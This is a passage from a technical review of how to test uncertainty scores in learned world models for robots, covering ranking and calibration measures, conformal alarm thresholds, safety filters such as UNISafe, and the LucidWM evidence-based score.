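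Suppose a tester trains the pendulum model five times and gets AUROCs of 0.58, 0.66, 0.71, 0.79 and 0.86 in the "new action" cell. The mean is 0.72, and a 95% interval based on the five values runs from 0.58 to 0.86. If the tester had instead taken 10,000 predictions from a single model, half of them wrong, and treated them as independent, an AUROC of 0.72 would have seemed accurate to within 0.01.

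Retraining shows how reliable a training method is. To answer a question about one released model, the tester can keep the model fixed and use the *bootstrap*, which means repeatedly drawing whole trials at random with replacement, recomputing the measure each time, and reporting the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Mittag and colleagues did this for their agents with 10,000 resamples.

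### The pendulum maps of 2024

In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of uncertainty with error across a whole space of states, using a pendulum. They wanted to know where an agent can safely learn from a model's rollouts. They recorded ten runs of 170 steps, all from the same start near the bottom, with a controller that drove the weight towards the upright position. On a chart of angle against velocity, the recordings form a spiral.

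They trained an ensemble on these runs, laid a grid over the chart, and made two colour maps of the grid points. One map showed the mismatch between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, calculated using the pendulum's equations. The other showed the disagreement among the ensemble's members. Mismatch and disagreement were both low near the spiral and higher away from it, and the areas of low disagreement coincided with the areas of low mismatch.

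A different score from the same ensemble, which compares one randomly chosen member with the rest combined, did worse. Its map was noisy, and near the upright position at low speed the score was low although the mismatch was high, which is confident extrapolation. The controller's equations suggest why the model was wrong there. After 170 steps, or 1.7 seconds, the swing still has about 43% of its starting size, so the recordings circle the upright position without settling on it. They include the upright angle at high speed and low speeds at other angles, but the upright angle at low speed is missing, which leaves a gap in joint coverage.

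The maps cover only the action the controller would choose in each state, so they contain no unseen actions. Frauenknecht and colleagues also judged the agreement by eye. Measuring it numerically would have let them compare the model with others and check whether the disagreement was the right size as well as in the right places.

### Measures of ranking

An alarm needs a threshold, which "Setting an alarm threshold and checking what it misses" covers. Several measures do without one. Take six invented predictions of the pendulum's angle, and count an error above 5 degrees as wrong:

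| Uncertainty score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 10° | 6° | 1° | 8° | 3° | 2° |
| Result | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right |

The *AUROC* is the fraction of pairs, each made of one wrong and one right prediction, in which the wrong prediction has the higher doubt score. If the wrong predictions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the right ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs. Both 0.9 and 0.6 are higher than all three right scores, while 0.4 is higher than 0.3 and 0.2 but below 0.5. The wrong prediction scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

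The AUROC depends on how large an error must be to count as wrong. With the limit at 7 degrees, only the errors of 10 and 8 degrees count, six of eight pairs are in order, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. The AUROC also doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so dividing them all by 100 leaves it unchanged. When errors are rare, it can make the score look more useful than it would be in practice. When Lu and colleagues tested how well ensemble spread picked out the worst 1% of errors in rollouts, the AUROC was 0.93, but the average precision was 0.25. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged predictions that are among the worst, averaged over possible thresholds.

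*Rank correlation* needs no limit for "wrong". Rank the six predictions by score and again by error, and let d be the difference between a prediction's two ranks. The correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here the squared differences sum to 16 and n is 6, so ρ is 0.54. This looks worse than the AUROC because rank correlation also counts misorderings within the wrong group and within the right group. In a real test, many of these may be between errors too small to matter. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the errors, so multiplying them all by a thousand would give the same ρ.

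A more practical measure is the *error left after discarding* the most uncertain predictions. The average error of all six predictions is 5 degrees. Discarding the two most uncertain lowers it to 3.5, compared with 3 if the tester could discard the two largest errors. Discarding the third most uncertain as well raises it to 4.3, compared with a best possible 2, because that prediction was good and the 8-degree error remains. Plotting the remaining error against the share discarded shows what a user gains by declining some predictions. However, an average can still hide one disastrous error among the predictions kept, and the curve will look good even if the discarded predictions are a whole difficult cell, including those the user needed.

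### Measures of size

*Coverage* directly tests whether error bars are the right size. For a bell-curve prediction, the interval μ ± 1.645σ should contain the true value 90% of the time, so the tester counts how often it does.

Suppose a model's 90% intervals, with 200 trials per cell, contain the true value this often:

| Test cell | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Both familiar | 91% |
| New start | 88% |
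| New action | 42% |

With 200 trials, chance can move the measured rate about 4 points either side of a true 90%, so 91% and 88% are both consistent with the model's uncertainty estimates, but 42% is not. If the errors follow a bell curve, a rate of 42% means they are typically about three times as large as the model's σ. The model's uncertainty most likely depends on the state and hardly at all on the action, which the tester can check by changing only the torque.

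The 88% coverage at unfamiliar angles could mean that the intervals widened to match larger errors, or that the model extrapolated accurately with intervals as narrow as before. Only the interval widths can distinguish these cases, so a table of coverage should include them. Widths also show when intervals are useless despite good coverage. For example, a model that gave an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an empty one otherwise would have 90% coverage.

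The bell curve is an assumption. When *CondUQ* sorted predictions into twelve groups by the expected spread of their errors, the errors in the group with the largest spread still did not follow a bell curve. If coverage is 42% because four predictions in ten are excellent and the rest are very wrong, tripling σ will not fix it. The tester can check coverage at several levels, such as 50%, 80% and 90%, instead of relying on a single multiplier.

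*Calibration error* summarises such gaps in one number. For a model that outputs probabilities, such as Mei and colleagues' probe, the tester groups predictions by confidence and finds the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group. The tester then averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight. For intervals, the tester can average the gap between nominal and actual coverage over several levels.

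A low calibration error does not mean that the uncertainty is informative. Prasad rescaled the agents' claims about risk to fit the true outcomes as closely as possible while keeping the claims in the same order. In the corridor with known gambles, the rescaled claims still identified 98 to 99% of the real differences in risk. In the video games, the rescaling reduced false claims by shrinking the largest claims to between 12% and 22% of their original size. The agents then passed the check, but their claims were too small to identify any real differences in risk.

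### How well ensembles have tracked error

Lu and colleagues compared ways of turning an ensemble's outputs into a single score, using two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In one set of tests, they trained the model on recordings of one behaviour and had it predict recordings of others. In the other, they looked for the errors that an agent exploits. They trained agents inside the model with nothing to discourage them from exploiting its errors, kept the five whose predicted reward most exceeded their real reward, and let them act in the model. They then loaded each state and action from these rollouts into the simulator to find the true next state.

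The table gives the rank correlation between score and squared error, averaged over the sets of recordings.

| Score | HalfCheetah, other behaviours | HalfCheetah, exploiting agents | Hopper, other behaviours | Hopper, exploiting agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the combined prediction | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
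| Largest variance predicted by any member | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| One random member against the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The simplest scores did best. The score in the last row also did badly in the 2024 maps, where it indicated high confidence near the upright pendulum. In HalfCheetah, all the better scores were weaker on exploiting agents, whose errors matter most to a planner.

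The linear correlations were lower than the rank correlations, and they distinguished between scores that had similar rank correlations. In Hopper, the largest predicted variance had a rank correlation of 0.71 on other behaviours but a linear correlation of 0.41, because many of its values bunched together at the top of its range. Such a score can order predictions fairly well and still make a poor penalty, since a planner subtracts the score's value, not its rank.

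These figures are good evidence that disagreement can track error when a model is tested on behaviour it was not trained on. They don't separate unfamiliar states from unfamiliar actions, and recordings of another behaviour contain familiar situations too. Some of the states that the exploiting agents reached in the model may also be impossible for the real robot to enter.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes error outside the training data as typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty. Vakalis's result under random behaviour is a clear exception, so a tester cannot assume that a new model will show this correlation.

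Ensemble disagreement can track a model's prediction errors and still correlate weakly with other outcomes, such as collisions. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested whether disagreement predicted collisions in a simulated robot moving among obstacles. The AUROC was 0.60 and the correlation 0.108. Penalising disagreement raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%, apparently because it steered the robot towards places that were predictable but close to obstacles. The robot had only a partial view of its surroundings, and Wang expects such penalties to work better where the full state is visible. The result does not show that disagreement failed to track the model's errors, because a model can predict a collision accurately and with justified confidence. A tester who wants to know whether disagreement predicts collisions therefore has to score it against collisions directly.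 Wang and colleagues' survey similarly treats prediction accuracy and usefulness for decisions as separate properties.

### Why each cell needs its own score

Pooling trials from different cells can produce a high correlation that exists in none of them. Suppose four trials in the "both familiar" cell and four in the "new action" cell give these results:

| Cell | Uncertainty scores | Errors |
|---|---|---|
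| Both familiar | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2°, 4°, 1°, 3° |
| New action | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 12°, 14°, 11°, 13° |

Within each cell, the rank correlation is exactly zero, so the score doesn't help identify the worse predictions there. Across all eight trials, the correlation is 0.76. With five cells arranged in the same way, it would be 0.96.

The pooled figure shows that both the score and the errors are higher for new actions, which is enough to warn a user that the model has left its training region. But it gives a planner comparing four unfamiliar pushes no information about which prediction is most reliable. The tester should report the comparison between cells and the correlation within each cell as separate results.

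Coverage and calibration have the opposite problem, because pooling can hide a failure. If 900 trials come from the "both familiar" cell in the coverage example and 50 from each of the others, the overall coverage is 88%, which hides the 42%. Opposite errors can also cancel exactly. A model that always states 80% confidence, and is right 95% of the time in one cell and 65% in another of equal size, has a pooled calibration error of zero.

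### Should doubt follow error or evidence?

All of these measures can compare uncertainty with the error that occurred. Uncertainty could reasonably be compared instead with how much relevant information the training data contained, and researchers disagree about which standard is right.

On one view, a model's doubt should rise with its prediction error. Users rely on the predictions, so an accurate one deserves confidence whether it falls inside or outside the training region. If the doubt score rose everywhere outside the recorded data, a planner could not use what the model had correctly generalised. Lu and colleagues lean towards this view, suggesting that agents trained in a model may succeed because it supplies states and actions that are far from the data but still follow the true dynamics.

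Lu and colleagues' measurements show that the same uncertainty scores can rank differently when judged against error than when judged against distance from the data. Ensemble spread had an AUROC of 0.90 for identifying the worst 10% of errors and 0.79 for identifying the 10% of cases furthest from the data. Comparing one random member with the rest did poorly on both, with 0.59 for error and 0.68 for distance. Lu and colleagues also mention a less favourable explanation for the ensemble's weaker result on distance. The network may have lost the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as in the planning latent that Fang and colleagues examined, in which case its confidence would not reflect how well it knows the dynamics.

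On the other view, a model's doubt should reflect how much evidence it has, because a prediction can be right by luck. Wen and colleagues object that existing scores are computed from the prediction itself and so still indicate high confidence about things the model has never encountered. The argument for this standard is that nobody knows a prediction's error when the model is used, and a model that is confident without evidence will be just as confident next time, when its prediction may be wrong.

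The two standards give different results for the pendulum with the missing corner. With that corner missing, the direct-drive machine and the one whose clutch slips produce identical recordings, so a model trained on either machine's recordings is the same. For a push of 1 N·m away from the bottom at 50 degrees, the model predicts an acceleration of −6.5 radians per second squared, with an error bar of, say, 0.05. This is correct for the direct-drive machine. If the slipping clutch passes on only half the torque, the true value for that machine is −7.0, and the model is wrong by ten error bars.

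The same model passes on one machine and fails on the other if its doubt should match its error. It fails on both if its doubt should instead reflect the evidence it had, because the recordings did not contain enough information to identify the machine.

When testers judge a model's confidence by the evidence for it, it is hard to decide what counts as evidence. An engineer who knows that the machine has no clutch has a good reason for confidence, even though that knowledge isn't in the recordings. Nam and colleagues also prove that, under the right conditions, data can support a new combination without containing it. A tester who measures evidence only by distance from the nearest recording would unfairly mark down a model that is confident for either reason.

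A tester can use AUROC to measure how well the model's uncertainty separates wrong predictions from right ones, and how well it separates trials outside the training region from trials inside it. A model that passes only the first test may have generalised well beyond its training region, or the trials may have used machines that happened to suit it.

With a simulator, the tester can build several machines that behave identically inside the training region and differently outside it, then run the same model on all of them. If half had the slipping clutch, the typical (root mean square) error at 50 degrees would be about 0.35, and an error bar of that size would satisfy both standards. However, the tester has to assume the proportion of machines with a clutch, because it cannot be determined from the recordings.

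## Setting an alarm threshold and checking what it misses

AUROC and rank correlation measure how well an uncertainty score orders predictions, but a robot also has to decide whether to use a particular prediction or fall back on something else. Systems usually make this decision with an *alarm threshold*, flagging any prediction whose score is above it.

A *miss* is a wrong prediction that the alarm does not flag, and a *false alarm* is a correct prediction that it flags. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

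### Which data to set it on

The tester sets the threshold on a *calibration set* of recordings from inside the training region that are not used for training or for the final test.

A threshold set on the training recordings would usually be too low. The members of an ensemble have all fitted those examples, so they agree on them more closely than on new swings of the same kind, and the alarm would go off during many ordinary swings. Setting the threshold on the test recordings would make the alarm look better than it is, because if a tester tries several thresholds and keeps the best, its score is partly luck. Wang and colleagues similarly advise testers of new model versions to declare the acceptance thresholds before looking at the final results.

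The tester could also include unfamiliar cases, such as pendulum starts at 150 degrees, and choose the threshold that catches most of the errors in them. But that threshold would suit only one kind of unfamiliar case, and the machine may encounter a different kind next.

### Conformal calibration with 199 scores

*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from ranks alone, so it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. With 199 calibration scores and a false-alarm target of 5%, it works like this:

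1. Run the model on 199 familiar cases and record the uncertainty score for each.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where α is the target, n is the number of scores and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k is 0.95 × 200 = 190.
4. Use the 190th smallest score as the threshold.

This works because, if all 200 cases come from the same source, the score of one new familiar case is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 when ranked with the 199. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the ten highest, and the chance of that is 10 in 200, or 5%.

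The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. For one particular set of 199 scores, the true rate will usually be between 2.5% and 8.5%. With 1,999 scores, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. With fewer than 19 scores, the formula gives a rank greater than the number of scores, so no finite threshold can guarantee the target.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The argument about ranks assumes the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change how probable they are. This assumption holds if the calibration cases and the new case are picked at random from the same recordings. It fails if the motor wears out, or if a planner starts choosing actions the recorded controller would not have chosen.

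The calculation uses only familiar cases, so the guarantee limits how often the alarm goes off inside the training region but not how many errors it misses outside. A random number used as the uncertainty score would also meet the guarantee by flagging 5% of familiar predictions, yet it would miss about 95% of wrong predictions, inside the region or outside. The straight-line pendulum model does even worse. Its error bar is always 0.027, so no score exceeds the threshold, and the model raises no false alarms and misses every error.

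### Calibrating on whole trajectories

Taking all 199 scores from one long recording can give a misleading threshold, because the steps of a trajectory are not exchangeable. Each state follows from the one before, so neighbouring scores are similar. If the recording shows a gentle swing of 20 degrees, all 199 scores may be low. A later swing of 55 degrees, also well inside the training region, could then set off the alarm at almost every step.

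The remedy is to treat each trajectory as one case. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) do this for UNISafe, a system that overrides a robot's risky actions. For each calibration trajectory, they find the score that at most 5% of its steps exceed. They then apply the conformal rule to these scores, one per trajectory. With 100 trajectories, the threshold is the 96th smallest score. This guarantees a probability of at least 95% that a new familiar trajectory will have no more than 5% of its steps above the threshold.

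They could instead have set the threshold using each trajectory's highest score, so that 95% of familiar trajectories would trigger no alarms. In practice, this threshold was too high and missed too many unfamiliar transitions, because ensemble disagreement is noisy and a single odd step can raise a trajectory's maximum.

Calibrating this way takes many more recordings. Seo and colleagues had 30 calibration trajectories for a task on a real robot, and their target was for 10% of familiar trajectories to break the limit. With so few recordings, the true share could easily be anywhere from 2% to 22%.

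### Counting misses and false alarms in each cell

Suppose a tester calibrates the pendulum model's alarm at 5% and runs 200 trials in each of three test cells, with these invented results:

| Test cell | Wrong predictions | Of these, flagged | Missed | Right predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | 0 | – | – | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| New start | 150 | 135 | 10% | 30 of 50 (60%) |
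| New action | 120 | 30 | 75% | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| The two unfamiliar cells pooled | 270 | 165 | 39% | 38 of 130 (29%) |

The alarm works for unfamiliar starts but largely fails for unfamiliar actions. The pooled miss rate of 39% doesn't describe either case, and it depends on how many trials the tester happened to run of each. With ten times as many new starts, it would fall to 15%, even though the alarm would be just as bad at catching wrong predictions about new actions.

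A miss rate means little unless the tester also reports false alarms. A model that flagged every prediction would have a miss rate of zero in every cell, but it would be useless because it would also flag all 330 right predictions. In the "new action" cell, the alarm flags 25% of wrong predictions and 10% of right ones, so it does slightly better than chance. If it flagged 25% of both, its miss rate would be the same, but it would do no better than chance.

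Flagging a correct prediction outside the training region is a false alarm if the alarm is meant to detect errors, but not if it is meant to detect a lack of supporting training data. By the second standard, the 30 flagged predictions in the "new start" cell are correct alarms.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the bad predictions about new actions, but it would also cause more false alarms in the familiar cell. The tester can plot the share of bad predictions caught against the false alarm rate to see whether any threshold is acceptable, but none will be if the score does not depend on the action.

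Percentages can also make an alarm look more usable than it is. Wang and colleagues recommend counting false alarms per operating hour and reporting results at the error rate expected in use. If the pendulum model makes ten predictions a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 1,800 false alarms an hour. If only one prediction in a hundred is wrong, and the alarm catches 90% of the wrong ones at that same false-alarm rate, only about 15% of its alarms will be for wrong predictions.

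The alarm also has to come early enough. In an example where the pendulum must not reach a cable at 150 degrees, a motor limited to 1 N·m cannot stop the weight in time if it rises past 140 degrees faster than about 1.5 radians per second. A warning at that point counts as a detection in the table but does not prevent the collision. Wang and colleagues therefore ask testers to report the time from the start of the problem to the first usable alert, and the deadline for acting on it.

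### UNISafe: an alarm that changes what the robot does

UNISafe builds the alarm into a *safety filter*, a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out. The filter uses a Dreamer-type latent world model. Its uncertainty score is the disagreement among five or ten small networks trained to imitate that model, calculated to exclude noise in the environment.

The filter treats high uncertainty as a kind of failure. Let ℓ(z) be a learned margin that is negative when the latent state z shows a known failure, such as a fallen block. If u is the disagreement about the step that led to z, ε the conformal threshold and κ a positive constant, the combined margin is

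m = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

which is negative if the robot has failed or if the model has left the region where its members agree. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the value of a state is

V = min{m, max over actions of V at the next state}

This value is the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on. A negative value means the robot can no longer avoid failure. The filter allows a proposed action if it leads to a value above a small limit, and otherwise a fallback policy takes over. The system can therefore steer away before the uncertainty rises, whereas a plain alarm would go off only afterwards.

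Seo and colleagues tested this on three tasks that use camera images. The first is a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. In one version, everything more than 0.6 m from the centre line is off limits, and the 1,000 training drives never go there, so the failure region is a set of held-out states. The car is simple enough to calculate exactly which states are safe, which let them measure what happens when the threshold is wrong:

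| Threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 98% | 43% |

A threshold slightly too high did much more harm than one slightly too low. The calibrated threshold did well, but the calibration used no unsafe states, so it didn't guarantee this result.

A score that measures how unusual the latent state is, ignoring the action, detected only 56% of unsafe states, compared with 87% when the same kind of score also received the action. The world model's predictions may explain the difference. In a similar example, when the imagined car drove into a region missing from the data, the model predicted that it would jump to a familiar, safe place. A score based only on how unusual the predicted state is would be low in that case.

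In another version, the car has to avoid a round obstacle, and the data include a few drives that hit it. LatentSafe, an earlier filter that considers only known failures, classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. The overall average again hides a difference in the dangerous cases. Over about 10,000 safe starting points, LatentSafe kept the car safe 98% of the time and UNISafe 97%, but on the 181 starts where the car was heading for the obstacle, the rates were 63% and 82%.

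Accounting for uncertainty mattered less with more training data. With no random drives in the training set, LatentSafe classified states no better than chance, while UNISafe averaged 84% accuracy across safe and unsafe states. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%.

### Blocks and a Jenga tower

In the second task, a simulated robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

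| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with a score that does not separate out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The version in the last row has the lowest failure rate, so anyone comparing filters by that measure alone would choose it, though the difference could be due to chance. It achieves that rate by overriding half of all actions and leaving more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished, which makes it a milder case of the model that flags everything.

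UNISafe also helped when the blocks changed in size, weight and friction. It cut failures from 52% without a filter to 22%, while LatentSafe cut them only to 49%. With the original blocks but a different program controlling the arm, LatentSafe raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. UNISafe lowered it to 15%, but 28% of attempts went unfinished.

The third task uses a real robot arm that pulls a block from a Jenga tower. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each toppled the tower, this time with a filter in place. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe. This large difference is evidence only about misses, because they did not replay successful sequences to count how many good moves the filter would interfere with. They do show an operator playing with little interference.

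Wang and colleagues point out that an alarm needs a backup and a rule for switching to it. UNISafe has both, and if the backup's action also produces disagreement above the threshold, the robot stops and asks for help. In demonstrations, the robot carried on when the target block was a new colour, because disagreement stayed below the threshold, but it stopped when the scene changed more. There were too few examples to estimate the rate of misses or false alarms.

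Seo and colleagues state that the conformal guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the safety of the whole system. The small networks are separate from the world model, so their disagreement may not reflect its errors. None of the tasks tests unfamiliar actions separately from unfamiliar states, so the results do not show whether UNISafe has the weakness in the invented table.

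### Why unfamiliar actions slip under the threshold

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) study that weakness in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*. They use the same conformal rule, stated as the share of familiar cases to accept, and note that calibration alone does not guarantee detection or safety.

Their example is again a simulated car and an obstacle, with only collision-free drives in the data. The recordings near the obstacle contain many states but few different steering commands, because most other commands would have caused a crash. The model therefore learns to respond only weakly to steering there. When they changed the command in those familiar states, the predicted next state still resembled the recorded ones, and the average distance to the nearest training examples stayed below the 90% threshold however large the change. Ensemble disagreement sometimes fell as the command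 moved further from the recorded one, because the members made the same mistake.

They also prove when this must happen. Suppose that changing the action by an amount d moves the true outcome by at least M × d but the model's prediction by at most L × d, with L smaller than M. Suppose also that the score rises by at most K for each unit the prediction moves. At the recorded action, let the prediction error be e and the score be γ below the threshold. Then the alarm accepts a prediction whose error exceeds E whenever

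(E + e) ÷ (M − L) < d ≤ γ ÷ (K × L)

On the pendulum, an extra newton-metre of torque changes the acceleration by 1 radian per second squared, so M is 1. If a model responds only a fifth as strongly (L = 0.2), with K = 1, e = 0.02 and γ = 0.3, then any torque between 0.65 and 1.5 N·m away from the recorded one gives an error above 0.5 without setting off the alarm. For the false-friction model, which ignores the torque, L is zero and there is no upper limit. The result applies to scores calculated from the predicted state alone, because a score that also receives the action can respond to it directly.

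The proposed remedy is an extra training term that penalises the model for responding too weakly to actions in well-covered states. It makes predictions for new actions differ enough from those for familiar ones to affect the score, but it does not make them accurate. In 200 simulated trials with a random driver, the term raised the share of safe drives from 60% to 80% when the filter used distance, but only from 38% to 44% when it used ensemble disagreement. In 50 trials on a real robot, the share rose from 24% to 38% with distance and from 15% to 75% with disagreement. A learned density model performed best in both settings, improving from 91% to 96% in simulation and from 90% to 100% on the robot.

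They repeated the block-pulling task using UNISafe's kind of filter. With the arm's controller held fixed, the failure rate was 24.3% without a filter, 19.6% with a filter built on the ordinary model and 15.0% with one built on the modified model. They also varied the threshold, using a controller trained inside the modified model:

| Familiar cases accepted | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
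|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.6% | 15.7% | 32.2% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 19.9% |
| 95% | 8.5% | 0.7% | 10.0% |

Tightening the threshold from 90% to 80% tripled the number of unfinished attempts and prevented almost no failures. The remaining failures may involve predictions with low uncertainty, which a stricter threshold does not catch, or have causes unrelated to uncertainty.

### A penalty instead of a threshold

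A planner can also use the score without any yes-or-no rule. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, add it to the cost of each plan. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on the same latent states as the world model. It reconstructs unfamiliar states poorly, so the reconstruction error serves as a measure of novelty. The planner minimises

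cost = distance from the goal + w × sum of the reconstruction errors along the plan

where w sets how much novelty counts. The tests use a simulated arm that pushes grains, pushes a rope or moves a cloth. The table shows how far the final arrangement was from the goal, averaged over five scenes, so lower is better. A weight of zero is plain DINO-WM, which they build on.

| Task | w = 0 | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
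|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grains | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Rope | 1.39 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| Cloth | 9.2 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 6.1 |

Every weight above zero helped with the rope and the cloth. However, the main comparison uses the best weight for each task, and the paper describes no separate scenes for choosing it. A calibration set avoids this problem. With five scenes per task, the uneven results for cloth also suggest a lot of noise.

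A penalty avoids an abrupt cut-off, but it has no false-alarm rate to check and never triggers a stop, so the planner still picks a plan when every plan is unfamiliar. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the method is biased against unseen states, including those the model would predict correctly. The penalty also scores only the predicted state, so it can miss a new action whose predicted outcome looks familiar.

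Seo and colleagues compared the two approaches on the block task. A controller trained with a penalty on disagreement failed 63% of the time. Adding the UNISafe filter to the same controller cut the failure rate to 26%, and 33% of attempts were unfinished.

### Harmless novelty and danger

An alarm that goes off whenever something looks unusual can have few misses and still be a poor guide to danger. Wang and colleagues propose comparing the model's uncertainty in unfamiliar states where nothing bad follows with its uncertainty just before the system breaks a safety limit. They give the example of a detector that responds to novelty in general but reports low uncertainty about a braking distance the model has wrong. They want the comparison reported together with task performance, the violation rate and the share of plans that the system rejected or shortened.

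For the pendulum, the harmless group could be releases from rest at 100 degrees with the motor off, where the weight falls back. The dangerous group would be the last half second before the weight hits the cable at 150 degrees. If the alarm goes off in 70% of the harmless cases and 30% of the dangerous ones, it is mostly interrupting safe operation. The tester should include only collisions that the model failed to predict in the dangerous group, since the model's confidence about the others is justified.

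The proposal includes no experiment. It also needs many violations, which are easy to produce in a simulator but hard to produce on a real machine.

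## A comparison of seventeen uncertainty scores

In September 2026, Wen and colleagues published a test that covers both unfamiliar surroundings and unfamiliar actions. On four world models, they compared seventeen uncertainty scores with the score from their own system, the Lucid World Model (LucidWM), which estimates how much experience supports each prediction.

### Reading the outputs as evidence

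LucidWM works with models that describe the next state by a set of variables, each with K possible classes. The *transition head* is the part of the model that outputs one number per class. A standard head turns these numbers into probabilities using only the differences between them, so adding 10 to every number doesn't change the probabilities.

LucidWM instead turns each number into an amount of evidence eᵢ, which is zero or more. The total is S, and the doubt is

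u = W ÷ (W + S)

where W is a constant, usually 2. The predicted probability of class i is

(1 − u) × eᵢ/S + u/K

With no evidence, the doubt is 1 and every class is equally likely.

Suppose the recordings contain eight hard pushes from the same pendulum angle, and the next angle fell in the first of three ranges six times, in the second twice and in the third never. If the evidence equals these counts, S is 8, the doubt is 0.2 and the predicted probabilities are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. An angle and push that never occurred together would have a doubt of 1, however often each occurred separately.

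DreamerV3's standard head mixes in a fixed 1% of uniform probability, which is the same formula with u fixed at 0.01. Solving 0.01 = 2 ÷ (2 + S) gives S = 198, the amount of evidence that the head assigns to every transition. With W = 1, the amount would be 99, again for every transition.

### Why the recordings do not fix the amount

Fitting the recordings determines the prediction but not S. Evidence of 6, 2 and 0 gives the same three probabilities as evidence of 12.67, 4.67 and 0.67, so both fit any recording equally well, although the total evidence is 8 in the first case and 18 in the second.

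LucidWM's training therefore includes a term that pulls all evidence towards zero. Evidence remains only where removing it would make the model fit the recorded transitions worse. For a table with a separate entry for each pairing, Wen and colleagues prove that the doubt is 1 wherever there are no recordings. A neural network shares its parameters across pairings, so they have to show by experiment that its evidence also falls outside the training region.

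The model can output its doubt before or after it receives the next image. When the image arrives, the model adds the evidence from it to the evidence behind the prediction, so an observation can never raise the doubt, even if the image contradicts the prediction. In the pendulum example, four units of evidence for the third range lower the doubt from 0.2 to 0.14. High doubt after an observation therefore indicates a lack of evidence, not a conflict between the image and the prediction.

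### A room that was sealed during training

In the first test, an agent sees a maze in first person through small images. The model trains with one room sealed off. The tester then opens the room and moves the agent along scripted routes, so that every score is computed on the same frames. The table shows some of the AUROCs for distinguishing frames of the new room from familiar ones, averaged over five training seeds.

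| Score | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer | EMERALD | OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LucidWM | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| LucidWM's formula on the unmodified model | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Separately trained evidence head | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Disagreement of five transition heads | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Ensemble of three full models | 0.21 | – | – | – |
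| Reconstruction error | 0.06 | – | 0.05 | 0.09 |

LucidWM had the highest AUROC on all four models. Its formula did much worse on an unmodified DreamerV3, so the improvement on DreamerV3 comes from LucidWM's changes to the model and its training. LucidWM needs no extra parameters or computation to produce its score, but adding it to a trained model requires retraining.

On DreamerV3, entropy (0.31) and the full ensemble (0.21) did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues explain that the new room is made of familiar walls, so the model makes sharp predictions there and the room looks more familiar than the rest of the maze by the usual scores. They ran the full ensemble only on DreamerV3, so its performance on the other models is untested.

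A score with an AUROC far below 0.5 still carries information. Reconstruction error was almost always lower in the new room than elsewhere. With its sign reversed, it would score 0.94 on DreamerV3, 0.95 on EMERALD and 0.91 on OC-STORM, beating LucidWM on two of the three. Nobody would have known to reverse it beforehand, and lower error is a poor sign of novelty in general. But the result shows that the new room's frames were easier to reconstruct than the familiar ones, as well as new to the model. A tester could separate the effect of novelty from that of easier frames by training several models, each with a different room sealed, so that every room is familiar to some models and new to others.

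LucidWM also did well as an alarm. With a threshold set on familiar frames, it went off inside the new room on 25 of 29 walks, while the same formula applied to the unmodified model never did. On ten further walks it went off eight times, while the full ensemble and entropy never did. The AUROC was above 0.5 at all 38 checkpoints that Wen and colleagues tried, so the ranking did not depend on when training stopped.

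### New paint and new layout

A score could pass the sealed-room test by reacting to unfamiliar colours or textures. Wen and colleagues therefore compare two changes to the maze:

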